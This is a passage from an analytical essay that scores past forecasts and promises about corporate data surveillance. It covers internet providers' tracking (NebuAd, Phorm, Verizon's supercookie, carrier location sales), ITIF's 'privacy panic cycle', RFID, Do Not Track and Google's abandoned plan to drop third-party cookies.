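| Claim | Made by | Date | Verdict | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon will sell its customers' information to other companies | EPIC and Junkbusters (reworded) | September 2000 | Did not come true, on public evidence | – |
| Amazon will not sell customers' information without notice and a choice | Amazon (a promise) | By May 2001 | Came true so far, on public evidence | – |
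| Always-on devices will record private conversations | EPIC (reworded) | July 2015 | Came true in part, by accident | 2 years 10 months |
| Smart speakers will secretly record conversations to choose ads | Popular belief | No single date | Did not come true, on the tests so far | – |
| Amazon's handling of children's Alexa data breaks the law | Center for Digital Democracy and others | 2019 | Came true, according to the FTC | About 4 years |
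| Police will get Ring footage without a warrant or the owner's consent | Electronic Frontier Foundation and others | August 2019 | Came true in part | 2 years 11 months |
| Ring will connect its police requests to Flock | Ring and Flock (an announced plan) | October 2025 | Did not come true | 4 months |

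## Did phone and internet providers become surveillance businesses?

Some critics thought internet providers were a greater danger than Google or Facebook, because providers carry all of their customers' traffic. Whether the critics were right depends largely on how much of that traffic a provider can read.

### What a provider can see

Internet traffic travels in small packets, each with a delivery address on the outside and content inside. A provider needs only the address to deliver a packet. With deep packet inspection equipment, it can also read the content, like a postal worker who opens letters.

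Suppose Joan, the runner with the bad knee, reads about knee surgery on a health website. If the site doesn't use encryption, her provider can see which page she opened and every word on it. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, prevents the provider from reading the page.

Joan's provider can usually still tell which site she visited. Before connecting, her browser has to look up the site's numerical address in a directory called the domain name system (DNS). It normally sends this request unencrypted, often to the provider's own computers. The browser also usually sends the site's name unencrypted when it starts an encrypted connection. The provider therefore learns that Joan visited a health site at 9:40 and roughly how much she downloaded.

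Encryption protects a message only on its way between the browser and the site. The health site can still record what Joan read, and so can any ad network whose code is on the page. When websites adopted HTTPS, they hid much of their users' browsing from providers, but not from Google and Facebook.

### Ohm's forecast

In August 2008, Paul Ohm, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, made the best-known prediction about providers. In *The Rise and Fall of Invasive ISP Surveillance*, Ohm (2008) called internet service providers (ISPs) the gravest threat to privacy in society and forecast "a coming storm of unprecedented and invasive ISP surveillance".

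In the short essay *The Greatest Threat to Privacy*, Ohm (2009) argued that providers had the means, motive and opportunity for surveillance. Their place on the network gave them the opportunity. They had recently acquired the means because computer speeds had grown faster than network speeds. Ohm compared the provider to a policeman watching passing cars, who had previously been too slow to inspect them all. The motive was money from behavioural advertising, and from film and music companies that might pay providers to catch people copying their work.

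Ohm thought providers were more dangerous than Google because people could avoid Google. Google also encrypted almost nothing by default at the time, so a provider could read its customers' Google searches. Computerworld's *Do ISPs pose a bigger online privacy threat than Google?* noted that not everyone agreed with him.

Ohm wanted the law to separate what providers needed to do, such as blocking attacks, from what they merely wanted to do. He argued that American wiretapping laws already restricted providers more than people realised.

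### NebuAd and Phorm

When Ohm published his paper, the first attempt to do what he feared was already failing. NebuAd, a Californian start-up founded in 2006, put equipment inside providers' networks that read customers' traffic and sorted them into hundreds of advertising categories. It paid the providers a share of the proceeds, and one provider expected at least $2.50 a month per user. At that rate, a provider with a million users would have made at least $30 million a year for very little work.

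At its height, NebuAd had deals covering about a tenth of American broadband customers. One provider, Cable One, tested NebuAd's system on 14,000 customers in Alabama for six months without telling them. Customers could opt out of the ads, but their provider still sent NebuAd their traffic.

In May 2008 Charter, a large cable company, announced that it would use NebuAd. Two members of Congress asked it to wait. In June the engineer Robb Topolski published a report showing that NebuAd placed cookies by adding its own code to the web pages people received, including pages from Google. Charter dropped the plan that month. By the end of the summer NebuAd had lost all its providers and its chief executive, according to *Lessons from the Fall of NebuAd*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. The post attributes this to Topolski's work and the bad publicity from three congressional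 hearings, since nobody in Congress had proposed a new law. NebuAd closed in 2009.

Phorm, its British counterpart, lasted longer. It made agreements with BT, Virgin Media and TalkTalk, which together served about 70% of British homes with broadband. Phorm's chief operating officer said, "We actually can see the entire Internet." BT had secretly tested the system on customers in 2006 and 2007. In April 2008 Britain's privacy regulator ruled that Phorm would be legal only if customers opted in, and the European Commission later began proceedings against Britain for failing to protect customers.

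BT abandoned Phorm in 2009. Phorm tried again in Brazil, Romania, Turkey and South Korea, but by the end of 2010 it had lost more than $107 million. It stopped trading in April 2016.

Charter's retreat meets the test for a prevented outcome because the company had a plan and dropped it under pressure from Congress and the public. Charter did so two months before Ohm published his warning, so the warning can't have caused the retreat. Ohm knew about these failures and still expected invasive surveillance by internet providers.

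### A promise to ask first

On 25 September 2008 AT&T, Verizon and Time Warner Cable testified to a Senate committee. Proskauer (2008), a law firm, reported that none of them was tracking its internet customers for advertising. The companies promised not to start without customers' "affirmative consent", so nobody would be included by default. Verizon's Tom Tauke said that technology for tracking people's behaviour to target ads "should only be used with the customer's knowledge and consent", according to eWeek's *Broadband Providers Vow to Protect User Privacy*. ClickZ's *ISPs Pledge Behavioral Ads to Be Opt-In* reported that Tauke also said Verizon was not ready to support legislation. Ohm called the promise an encouraging first step and wrote that he had never hoped so sincerely to be wrong.

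#### Verizon's header

In December 2012 Verizon began adding a unique code to its mobile customers' web requests. It did not tell customers until October 2014, according to the Associated Press' *Verizon to pay $1.4M in 'supercookie' FCC settlement* (2016), and did not let them opt out until March 2015.

People called the code a "supercookie", but deleting cookies did not remove it, because Verizon's network added it in a header after the request had left the phone. Any website that received the request could read the code.

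Mintz's *Verizon Settles Supercookie Probe with FCC* (2016) reports that at least one of Verizon's advertising partners used a Verizon code carried in browser requests to restore deleted cookies. Suppose an ad network identifies a browser by cookie 48213, and the browser's requests always carry the Verizon code QX7. If the owner deletes all cookies, the browser looks new the next day, but its requests still carry QX7. The ad network can look up that code and put cookie 48213 back.

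The advertising company Turn first defended its use of the header by saying it used the "most stable identifier" it could. A few days later, it said it would stop, according to MediaPost's *FCC Fines Verizon $1.35 Million For Broadband Privacy Violations* (2016).

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, settled with Verizon in March 2016 for $1.35 million, about five minutes of the company's revenue. The settlement required Verizon to get customers' consent before sharing the code with other companies for advertising (Arnold & Porter's *FCC Fines Verizon Wireless US$1.35 Million for Use of Tracking Cookies* (2016)), but allowed it to track customers within Verizon as long as they could opt out. Nate Cardozo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation predicted that other companies would now "think twice" before tracking people without consent, the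 Associated Press reported. That prediction is too vague to score.

Verizon's promise to ask customers first had lasted a little over four years. AT&T kept closer to the wording of its promise. From 2013 it charged people in Austin, Texas, $99 a month for fast fibre internet, or $70 if they let it use their searches and the pages they visited to choose ads. Customers who took the lower price had consented, but those who refused paid $348 more a year. AT&T dropped the scheme in 2016.

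### Swire and Feamster

In 2015 the FCC classified internet providers as common carriers, like phone companies, which gave it a duty to protect their customers' information. While it was deciding on rules, Swire, Hemmings and Kirkland, in *Online Privacy and ISPs*, published in February 2016, challenged the belief that providers see everything. Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, and his co-authors gave three reasons:

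- The average user had 6.1 connected devices and moved between home, office and mobile networks, so each provider carried only part of their traffic.
- In one set of data from the internet's main links, HTTPS had grown from 13% of traffic in April 2014 to 49%. An industry estimate put encrypted traffic at 70% by the end of 2016.
- Some people used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide even the names of the sites they visit from their provider.

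They added that the ten largest sellers of online advertising earned more than 70% of the revenue, and that none had reached that position by being an internet provider.

The paper's funders included Broadband for America, a group whose supporters included AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. Eggerton reported in *Study* that Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy said the money raised questions about the paper's conclusions. The paper states that the views are its authors' own.

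Nick Feamster, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied within days in Princeton CITP's *What Your ISP (Probably) Knows About You*. He had studied traffic from volunteers' home routers and, without reading any content, could tell which devices a household owned, how heavily it used them and sometimes when people were likely to be home. Many smart devices didn't encrypt their traffic at all, and a thermostat's DNS lookup of its manufacturer's address was enough to identify it. A VPN could fail to hide these lookups if the user set it up incorrectly.

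Rieke, Robinson and Yu (2016), in *What ISPs Can See*, objected to measuring encryption by traffic volume. An ultra-high-definition film can use more than 40 gigabytes, while the WebMD page on pancreatic cancer used less than 2 megabytes. The film counts for over 20,000 times as much traffic, but the page is far more sensitive, and WebMD didn't offer encryption. In each of three categories (health, news and shopping), more than 85% of the 50 most popular sites didn't encrypt browsing by default.

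They also described ways to learn about encrypted pages from the size and timing of the packets. In one early study, about 60% of the web pages could be identified this way. But they didn't know of any provider using such methods, or of any large provider misusing DNS records. Feamster likewise said he was describing what providers could see, and that he didn't know whether they looked at it.

Much of this dispute was about emphasis. Providers still saw a great deal, as the critics said, but Swire and colleagues were right that they did not see everything. Swire and colleagues also correctly forecast that encryption would keep spreading. Free certificates made HTTPS cheap, and from 2018 Google's Chrome browser labelled unencrypted sites "not secure". Most of the web pages people load now use HTTPS. In 2020 Firefox began to encrypt DNS lookups by default for Americans, which closed part of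 the gap that Feamster had pointed to.

### The rules that Congress repealed

In October 2016 the FCC voted to require providers to get customers' consent before using or sharing sensitive information, including their browsing history. Providers complained that Google and Facebook faced no such rule. Ohm answered that people can't avoid their provider, and that the provider's picture of a customer was one "other companies would pay a king's ransom" to access, according to the Benton Foundation's *ISPs' Data About Consumers Is Worth 'A King's Ransom,' Privacy Guru Says*. Swire (2016) repeated to the Senate that providers' view of their customers was far from complete.

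Congress repealed the rules in the spring of 2017, before the consent requirement took effect. The procedure it used also bars the FCC from adopting substantially similar rules (Kelley Drye, *FCC Staff Report Puts Spotlight Back on ISP Data Collection*).

Supporters of the rules predicted that providers would sell people's browsing histories to the highest bidder. Campaigners raised money to buy the histories of politicians who had voted for repeal, but no provider offered individuals' histories for sale. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's more careful list of things providers might do included selling data to marketers and adding trackers that users couldn't delete. Providers had already tried everything on the list.

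Opponents said little would change, since the rules had never applied. Comcast, the largest cable company, said it didn't sell its customers' individual browsing histories and had no plans to. There is no public evidence that it has sold them since.

### Selling people's locations

While people argued about browsing histories, AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint were selling access to their customers' locations. A phone regularly contacts the nearest mast, so its carrier always knows roughly where it is. The carriers sold this access through middlemen to companies that needed it, such as roadside assistance services.

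In 2018 journalists revealed that one buyer, Securus, let police look up the locations of people's phones. Officers were supposed to upload a warrant or similar document, but a Missouri sheriff got results after uploading "utterly irrelevant materials", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). T-Mobile's chief executive promised that June not to sell customers' locations to "shady middlemen". In January 2019 a bounty hunter located a T-Mobile phone for a reporter who paid $300. The companies ended their location-data programmes that year.

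The FCC could still act, because an older law protects phone customers' information. In 2024 it fined T-Mobile $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million. All four paid and then appealed, arguing that the FCC had denied them a jury trial. One appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine, and two others upheld the rest.

On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC, but on the ground that its fines aren't binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department then has to sue and prove its case to a jury from scratch. That makes the fines a weaker deterrent than they seemed in 2024, and the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay.

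This was a serious breach of privacy, but Ohm had not predicted it. It mainly involved handing over data, while his forecast was about reading internet traffic.

### What the FTC found

In 2019 the FTC ordered AT&T, Verizon, Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile and Google Fiber to provide information about how they used customers' data. Together these companies made up about 98% of the mobile internet market. The FTC also sent orders to three advertising businesses that belonged to AT&T and Verizon, and it published the results in October 2021.

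The FTC staff found that several providers combined data from their different services and used browsing and app records to target ads. Some put customers into categories by race or sexual orientation. Several promised not to sell personal data, but let other companies use and profit from it under terms in the fine print.

Customers could opt out in theory, but at one provider this took nine separate selections, and fewer than 2% of subscribers did so, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. In 2008, NebuAd had reported an opt-out rate below 1%. The providers' 2008 promise to ask customers first mattered so much partly because so few people opt out.

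The staff concluded that many of these providers "can be at least as privacy-intrusive as large advertising platforms". This supports Ohm, but Kelley Drye points out that the six companies may not be typical, that the staff didn't establish how extensively the companies combined data, and that the report didn't call any practice unfair or deceptive. The report also mostly didn't name the company behind each practice, so outsiders can't use it to check a particular provider's promises.

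### Buying advertising companies and selling them again

A provider could be very intrusive and still make little money from it. Verizon and AT&T both spent heavily to find out.

Verizon bought AOL in 2015 for $4.4 billion and Yahoo's internet business in 2017 for about $4.5 billion, and merged them. It hoped to combine its data on phone customers with two large advertising businesses, and expected the merged business to bring in $10 billion a year by 2020. In 2018 the business took in $7.7 billion, about 6% of Verizon's revenue, and Verizon wrote down the business's value by $4.6 billion. In 2021 Verizon sold 90% of it to the investment firm Apollo in a deal worth $5 billion.

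AT&T bought the ad exchange AppNexus in 2018, reportedly for $1.6 billion, and renamed it Xandr. Microsoft bought it in 2022, reportedly for about $1 billion.

Even at its height, Verizon was far from being a surveillance business. Much of the $7.7 billion came from ads on AOL's and Yahoo's own pages, and Verizon could have deleted every record of its phone customers' browsing and kept nearly all its income.

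Several things probably contributed to these failures. Encryption hid the most useful part of the traffic. Google and Facebook already had data on people's searches and friendships, and accounts that worked on every device, and advertisers had little reason to go elsewhere. Customers and politicians also objected more strongly to tracking by companies that people already paid every month. The evidence doesn't show which of these mattered most.

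Ohm was right that providers wanted to make money from customers' traffic. They kept trying for more than a decade, and the largest ones did use browsing records for ads. But he overestimated the scale, because no large American provider is known to have made a lasting business of reading the content of its customers' traffic. He was also partly wrong about what would stop it. Congress passed no new law and repealed the FCC's rules, yet surveillance by providers stayed more limited than he had predicted. Existing law and political pressure helped to end NebuAd, but websites did more to protect people from their providers by adopting encryption, which Ohm had mentioned only as an exception.

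### The scores

The table lists Ohm's forecast and his reason for it in separate rows. The lag for his "king's ransom" claim ends at Verizon's sale of its advertising business.

| Claim | Made by | Date | Verdict | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers will monitor customers' internet use on an unprecedented scale | Ohm | August 2008 | Came true in part | 4 years 4 months |
| Advertising money will tempt them to do it | Ohm (his reason) | August 2008 | Came true | 4 years 4 months |
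| Providers threaten privacy more than Google does | Ohm | August 2008 | Cannot be scored | – |
| Verizon will track customers for ads only with their consent | Verizon (a promise) | September 2008 | Did not come true | 4 years 3 months |
| Encryption will keep reducing what providers can see | Swire and colleagues | February 2016 | Came true | A few years |
| Other companies will think twice about tracking without consent | Cardozo | March 2016 | Cannot be scored | – |
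| Companies would pay a king's ransom for providers' data | Ohm | 2016 | Did not come true, on public evidence | About 5 years |
| After the repeal, providers will sell individual browsing histories | Supporters of the FCC rules | March 2017 | Did not come true, on public evidence | – |
| Comcast will not sell individual browsing histories | Comcast (reworded) | March 2017 | Came true so far, on public evidence | – |
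| T-Mobile will not sell locations to "shady middlemen" | T-Mobile (a promise) | June 2018 | Came true in part, after a delay | Less than a year |

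## Which warnings failed, and did the sceptics forecast better?

Critics of the technology companies were often wrong when they warned that personal data would be sold. On public evidence, Amazon never sold its customers' information, and no internet provider sold individual browsing histories after Congress repealed the FCC's rules. Sceptics also argue that people remember the warnings about Google and Facebook because those companies became so powerful, and forget the harmless technologies that alarmed privacy groups just as much.

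### The privacy panic cycle

Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn made the fullest case for this view in *The Privacy Panic Cycle*, a 2015 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015) describes four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people use the new technology or worry about it. In "Rising Panic", privacy groups raise the alarm, and journalists and politicians spread it. In "Deflating Fears", people try the technology and find it useful. In "Moving On", most people no longer believe the warnings, and the cycle starts again with the next technology.

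Castro and McQuinn's historical examples are the portable camera of the late 1800s, the transistor, and radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that identify an object by radio to a nearby reader. ITIF wrote in its summary that dire warnings "routinely fail to materialize". It also argued that false alarms do harm, noting that seven in ten consumers had said privacy concerns would keep them from using Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small screen. In ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?*, Castro advised policymakers to step in only when there is clear harm.

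ITIF gets money from many of the companies that privacy groups criticise. *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile, Comcast, Charter and the AI company Anthropic among ITIF's donors of more than $10,000. The list is recent, so it doesn't show who funded ITIF in 2015, but it is a good reason to check ITIF's examples.

The camera is a weak example of a failed warning. Wittes and Liu recount in *The privacy paradox* that the 1890 article that led to American privacy law named "instantaneous photographs" as a threat. About ten years later, a flour company put a young woman's portrait on thousands of advertising posters without asking her. She sued and lost in 1902, and the next year New York made it illegal to use people's pictures in advertising without their written consent. Laws like this may be one reason people stopped worrying about cameras.

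Henwood (2015) makes this argument more generally in *Panic in Privacy City*, a post on the blog of New Zealand's privacy regulator. Henwood thinks privacy scares alert businesses to dangers and help to shape the law, so a warning that doesn't come true may still have been useful. This is reasonable, but it needs evidence in each case.

### RFID tags

The RFID case supports the sceptics better. In *Accommodating RFID Technology and Expectations of Privacy*, a paper for EPIC, Plichta (2004) warned that anyone who could track tagged goods could also track the people carrying them, in shops and outside. That September, according to Schuman (2004), two television networks reported fears that tags would let others follow shoppers for miles. Schuman was not very worried, because most retailers could barely get a consistent reading from a tag.

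RFID Journal's *Spychips Book Fails to Make Its Case* reviewed a book by two campaigners against RFID tags and said it "does not include one single concrete example" of someone whose privacy the tags had invaded. Many clothes shops now use the tags to count stock, and there is still no public evidence that retailers use them to follow customers.

Critics had more effect on passports. The MIT Press Reader's *Radio-Frequency Identification* describes a 2004 letter in which 39 privacy groups opposed putting RFID chips in them. The US government issued the chipped passports anyway, but it first added shielding to the cover and a lock that opens only after a reader has scanned the printed page. The original design had neither, which is evidence that critics helped prevent the snooping by strangers they had warned about. At least four states also banned compulsory chip implants in people, although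 that threat was mostly imaginary.

The eWeek column *Overblown RFID Privacy Fears Still Merit Attention* called the mobile phone "a much bigger privacy threat", since it could track a shopper's location far better than an RFID tag. That judgment held up well, as journalists found in 2018 that the big American phone companies were selling access to their customers' locations. The RFID critics were right that businesses would record where people go, but their forecast still counts as a failure because they named tags as the means.

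### Six fears from 2015

Castro and McQuinn chose their historical examples knowing how they had ended, so the examples are poor evidence for a general rule, just as a list of famous warnings that came true would be. Their list of panics still under way is a better test because they wrote it before anyone knew the outcomes. The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer, who spoke at the report's launch, names six of these panics in Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015).

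ITIF didn't make a separate forecast for each technology, but its theory implies that the main warning about each one would fail:

| Technology | Main warning | What happened | Was ITIF right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural advertising | Companies will join up records of what people do across the web | Facebook began using its records from other sites in 2014, and Google joined browsing to named accounts in 2016 | No |
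| Facial recognition | Companies will collect faces without consent | Facebook paid $650 million in Illinois and $1.4 billion in Texas to settle claims that it had done this | No |
| Connected cars | Cars will report on their drivers | The FTC alleged in 2025 that General Motors had sold drivers' locations and driving habits, and that insurers used the data to set prices | No |
| Internet of Things | Household devices will spy on their owners | Vizio settled charges in 2017 that 11 million of its televisions had recorded what people watched, but tests of smart speakers found no constant recording | In part |
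| Wearable technology | Devices will expose what their wearers do | Fitness trackers became ordinary, though in 2018 a public map from the exercise app Strava revealed the outlines of military bases | In part |
| Drones | Companies will use them to watch individuals | Companies mostly use them for filming, surveying and delivery, though police do use them to watch people | Yes |

ITIF was right in one case, partly right in two and wrong in three. A different choice of "main warning" could change some of these verdicts, especially the one for drones. But ITIF was already wrong about behavioural advertising when it published, since Facebook had begun tracking people across the web more than a year earlier. Its press release also listed search engines among the current panics, although Google had given itself permission in 2012 to link people's searches to their email.

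The theory wrongly treats a decline in people's fears as evidence about companies' conduct. In a follow-up, ITIF (2016) cited a Pew survey as further support for the cycle because people were most accepting of familiar technologies such as workplace cameras and loyalty cards. But people can get used to a practice that critics predicted correctly. Gmail users got used to ads that drew on their messages, but that doesn't make the 2004 letter about Gmail wrong.

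ITIF (2025) still holds its view, calling complaints about large technology companies, including that they are "surveilling society", superficial. In support, it said that Alphabet "makes a search engine", which is true but leaves out how Alphabet makes money from it.

### Predicted conduct and predicted harm

A forecast about conduct, such as that Google will link people's email to their searches, can be right even if the forecast that people will suffer because of it is wrong. Much of the argument between critics and sceptics comes from mixing up the two, with critics pointing to the conduct they predicted while sceptics ask who was harmed.

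The answer depends on what counts as harm. Thierer, who mostly agreed with ITIF, thought its report had avoided the question of what harm means. If watching people without their consent is a harm in itself, harm followed whenever a company did what critics had predicted. If harm means losing money, safety or opportunities, the critics need further evidence, which they have only for some claims.

There is good evidence of harm where records reached someone with power over the person in them. A Missouri sheriff looked up people's phones without a valid warrant, and according to the FTC, a Ring employee watched women in their bedrooms. There is also evidence of harm from targeting. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case alleging that its system for delivering housing ads discriminated by race and other characteristics, and agreed to change the system. If the FTC is right about General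 Motors, some drivers paid more for insurance because of data their cars collected.

The evidence is weak for the most alarming harm, that personal data would let someone swing elections. Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica's profiles changed a result. Britain's data-protection regulator, which had seized the company's records, reported in 2020 that the company's methods mostly relied on commonly available technology.

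The well-documented harms fell on a small share of users, as Bob Briscoe, a researcher at British Telecom, expected. In a comment for Pew Research Center's *The Future of Privacy* (2014), he wrote that sharing data makes life easier for most people, while the bad cases "tend to be very serious but relatively rare". If he was right, most users' experience is a poor guide to how bad the harm is, just as most drivers' experience is a poor guide to how bad car crashes are.

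Wittes and Liu make a better sceptical argument than ITIF does. They accept that life online is trackable, but say critics count the privacy that technology takes away and ignore the privacy it provides. They give the example of a pregnant teenager looking for an abortion provider, who may care far more about hiding her search from her parents than from Google.

Any fair estimate of harm should include this benefit, but the benefit depends on who might see the records later. In 2022 police in Nebraska used a warrant to get a teenager's Facebook messages with her mother about abortion pills, and courts later jailed both women.

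#### Did people leave?

Some critics called on people to quit Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica story, but few did. Facebook had 1.45 billion daily users in early 2018 and 1.52 billion at the end of the year. In Europe, daily users fell from 282 million to 278 million by the autumn but returned to 282 million by the end of the year. WhatsApp lost more goodwill over its new terms in 2021 but also kept growing.

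Sceptics see the fact that users stayed as proof that they don't mind being tracked. But optimists had relied on people leaving companies that went too far. Randall Rothenberg's claim that consumers were policing the internet well and Google's claim that it couldn't risk losing its users' trust both assumed this would happen. Srinivasan argues that Facebook's users stayed because they had no comparable alternative. Apple's experience supports this, since most iPhone users refused when it began asking them in 2021 whether each app could track them. Many people will refuse tracking if it is easy to do so, but won't give up their friends and photos to avoid it.

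### Do Not Track

Many optimists forecast that the industry would regulate itself. In December 2010 the FTC's staff proposed Do Not Track, a single browser setting that would let people refuse tracking on every site. The browser would add a signal to each request it sent, but the signal would not block tracking, so the system would work only if the companies receiving it chose to obey.

On 23 February 2012 the advertising industry announced at the White House that it would honour people's browser settings against tracking. Arnold & Porter's *Consumers to Control Industry's Cookie Appetite* (2012) reported that the companies that agreed, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, delivered nearly 90% of behavioural ads. W3C (2012), the web's main standards body, quoted a White House statement that leading companies were "committing to use Do Not Track technology".

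Leibowitz (2012) said in *Remarks of FTC Chairman Jon Leibowitz at White House Privacy Event* that consumers "will be able to opt out of tracking" through their browsers or an icon on the ads. He promised that the FTC would enforce the industry's rules if the industry didn't.

W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) noted that all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal. But the companies that received it couldn't agree with privacy groups about what it required. Advertisers wanted it to stop only targeted ads, while privacy groups wanted it to stop data collection too. Microsoft then turned the signal on by default, which let advertisers argue that it didn't express anyone's choice. The advertising industry's alliance left the talks in 2013, and Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014.

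The W3C group working on the Do Not Track standard closed on 17 January 2019, according to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*. The group's final document, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, explains that too few had adopted the system to justify further work. At least one website, the New Zealand regulator's, promises visitors that it respects the signal.

The idea did better once it had legal force. California requires businesses to treat a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, as a request to stop selling or sharing a person's data. From January 2027, its Opt Me Out Act will also require browsers to offer such a signal. In January 2026, the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, launched another tool that lets residents ask hundreds of data brokers to delete their information with a single request, according to its *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026).

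### Google's plan to drop cookies

On 14 January 2020 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the one running the site a person is visiting. Ad networks used these cookies to follow a browser from one site to another, such as from a marathon article to a pasta recipe. "Our intention is to do this within two years," Google wrote on its Chromium Blog, provided that replacement tools could meet the needs of users, websites and advertisers.

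One of the replacements was Topics, in which Chrome itself would keep a list of the user's interests and tell advertisers some of them. Google postponed the deadline three times. The last two delays moved it to the second half of 2024 and then to early 2025 (Fortune, 2024). In July 2024 Google said it would keep the cookies and ask users to choose whether to allow them. In April 2025 it dropped the plan to ask users, and in October it retired Topics and several other replacements.

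Lack of concern for privacy doesn't fully explain the reversal. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2025), had worried that Google would stop rival ad companies from tracking people while keeping the ability itself. In 2022 Google made binding commitments to involve the CMA in designing the replacements for cookies and not to favour its own advertising business. Tests later suggested that websites would earn materially less with the new tools than with cookies. When Google asked to be released from the commitments, all 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation objected. The CMA released it anyway because Google had dropped the plan that caused the concern.

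Google had stated an intention with conditions attached, so calling it a broken promise would be harsh, but it clearly failed as a forecast. Apple, which had no large advertising business to protect, blocked the same cookies by default in Safari in 2020.

Sceptics forecast well when they argued from technical limits. Schuman doubted the tags because shops could barely read them, and Peter Swire and colleagues correctly expected encryption to hide more and more from internet providers. Sceptics and other optimists did much worse when they expected companies to restrain themselves. Castro and McQuinn wrote that "social norms dissuade many practices that are feasible but undesirable". Norms didn't stop behavioural advertising from spreading, and the industry's own rules didn't make Do Not Track work.

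### What 2,511 people expected of 2025

Pew Research Center and Elon University asked thousands of internet experts whether policymakers and technologists would create a "secure, popularly accepted, and trusted privacy-rights infrastructure" by 2025. It had to let businesses make money from data and give people easy ways to protect their own data. Of the 2,511 people who answered, 55% said no and 45% said yes. They had chosen to take part, so the figures don't represent experts in general. According to Elon University's *The 2014 Survey*, they answered between late November 2013 and early January 2014, a few months after the first Snowden documents appeared.

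The best argument that the sceptics forecast better is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Companies need a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data. People can demand to see or delete their data, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. The GDPR is a privacy-rights infrastructure, and companies still make plenty of money under it.

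However, the question also required something that was easy to use and that the public trusted. Europeans mostly encounter their rights through cookie banners, which many click away without reading. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rules to cut the number of banners.

The US had even less to show, as it still had no general federal privacy law. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reported that supporters of a new federal bill said 22 states had passed privacy laws. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reported that backers presented the bill as an extension of the state laws, while opponents thought it favoured companies over consumers. In September, Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026) reported that experts didn't expect Congress to pass a federal privacy law this year.

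The question should therefore resolve as "no". Someone could defend "yes" by counting only Europe and only legal rights, but they would have to ignore the words "popularly accepted", "trusted" and "easy-to-use".

The Brier score depends on how you interpret the votes. If the 45% stands for a 45% chance of "yes", the score is 0.45² ≈ 0.20, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But a share of votes is not a probability, since all 2,511 people would have voted "no" if each had thought "no" was 55% likely. If each person was instead 70% sure of their own answer, the 55% who were right score 0.09 each and the 45% who were wrong score 0.49, for an average of 0.27, which is worse than always saying 50%. Either way, one question is too few to show whether these people could forecast.

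Their written reasons are more informative. One anonymous optimist expected "an international consensus" by 2025 that would harmonise national privacy rules around the world, which didn't happen. The pessimists also made mistakes. Clifford Lynch, who ran the Coalition for Networked Information, expected only "a small fringe of technically savvy people" to keep using technology to protect their privacy. Two years later, WhatsApp encrypted the messages of a billion people, who needed no technical skill to benefit. Another pessimist thought privacy would be "only a concern for cranks", but 22 state legislatures have since passed privacy laws.

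### The scores

| Claim | Made by | Date | Verdict | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops and others will use RFID tags to track people | EPIC (reworded) | June 2004 | Did not come true, on public evidence | – |
| Advertisers will honour Do Not Track settings | The advertising industry (a promise) | February 2012 | Did not come true | At most 6 years 11 months |
| No trusted, easy-to-use privacy infrastructure will exist by 2025 | 55% of the Pew and Elon respondents | Winter 2013–14 | Came true | – |
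| Countries will harmonise their privacy rules by 2025 | An anonymous respondent | Winter 2013–14 | Did not come true | – |
| Only a small fringe will use technology to protect their privacy | Lynch | Winter 2013–14 | Did not come true | About 2 years |
| The main warnings about six new technologies will fail | ITIF (implied) | September 2015 | Came true for one, in part for two | – |
| Chrome will drop third-party cookies within two years | Google (reworded) | January 2020 | Did not come true | 2 years |

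## Why did some companies change course and others not?

Apple blocked the cookies that Google decided to keep. Facebook dropped promises about data, while Amazon kept its promise not to sell customers' information. Scholars have said that companies gave way because of a shortage of money, weak laws and the loss of competitors. Others point to stock-market listings, acquisitions or simply profit.

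These explanations predict different timing. If companies used personal data because they were short of money, they should have started in bad years. If rivals had been holding them back, they should have started when the rivals left. If they did it because it was profitable, they should have started in good years too.

### Google and the dot-com crash

*Surveillance capitalism or democracy* (Zuboff, 2022) dates the change at Google to 2000 and 2001, when the dot-com bubble burst and the company's investors threatened to pull out. Google had planned to make money by licensing its search engine. Its engineers then found that they could use records of people's searches and clicks to predict which ads those people would click. Zuboff calls these records "behavioural surplus", meaning data beyond what a company needs to improve its service. Zuboff (2019) reports that Google's revenue rose from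 $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

The dot-com crash is a good explanation for Google's turn to advertising, which its founders had criticised in 1998, but a weaker one for its surveillance of users. Suppose two shops want to advertise beside searches for "running shoes". One offers $1 a click, and one searcher in 100 clicks its ad. The other offers 50 cents, and four in 100 click. Google earns an average of 1 cent each time it shows the first ad and 2 cents each time it shows the second, so it should favour the lower bidder. It can work this out by counting the clicks on each ad, without knowing who clicked.

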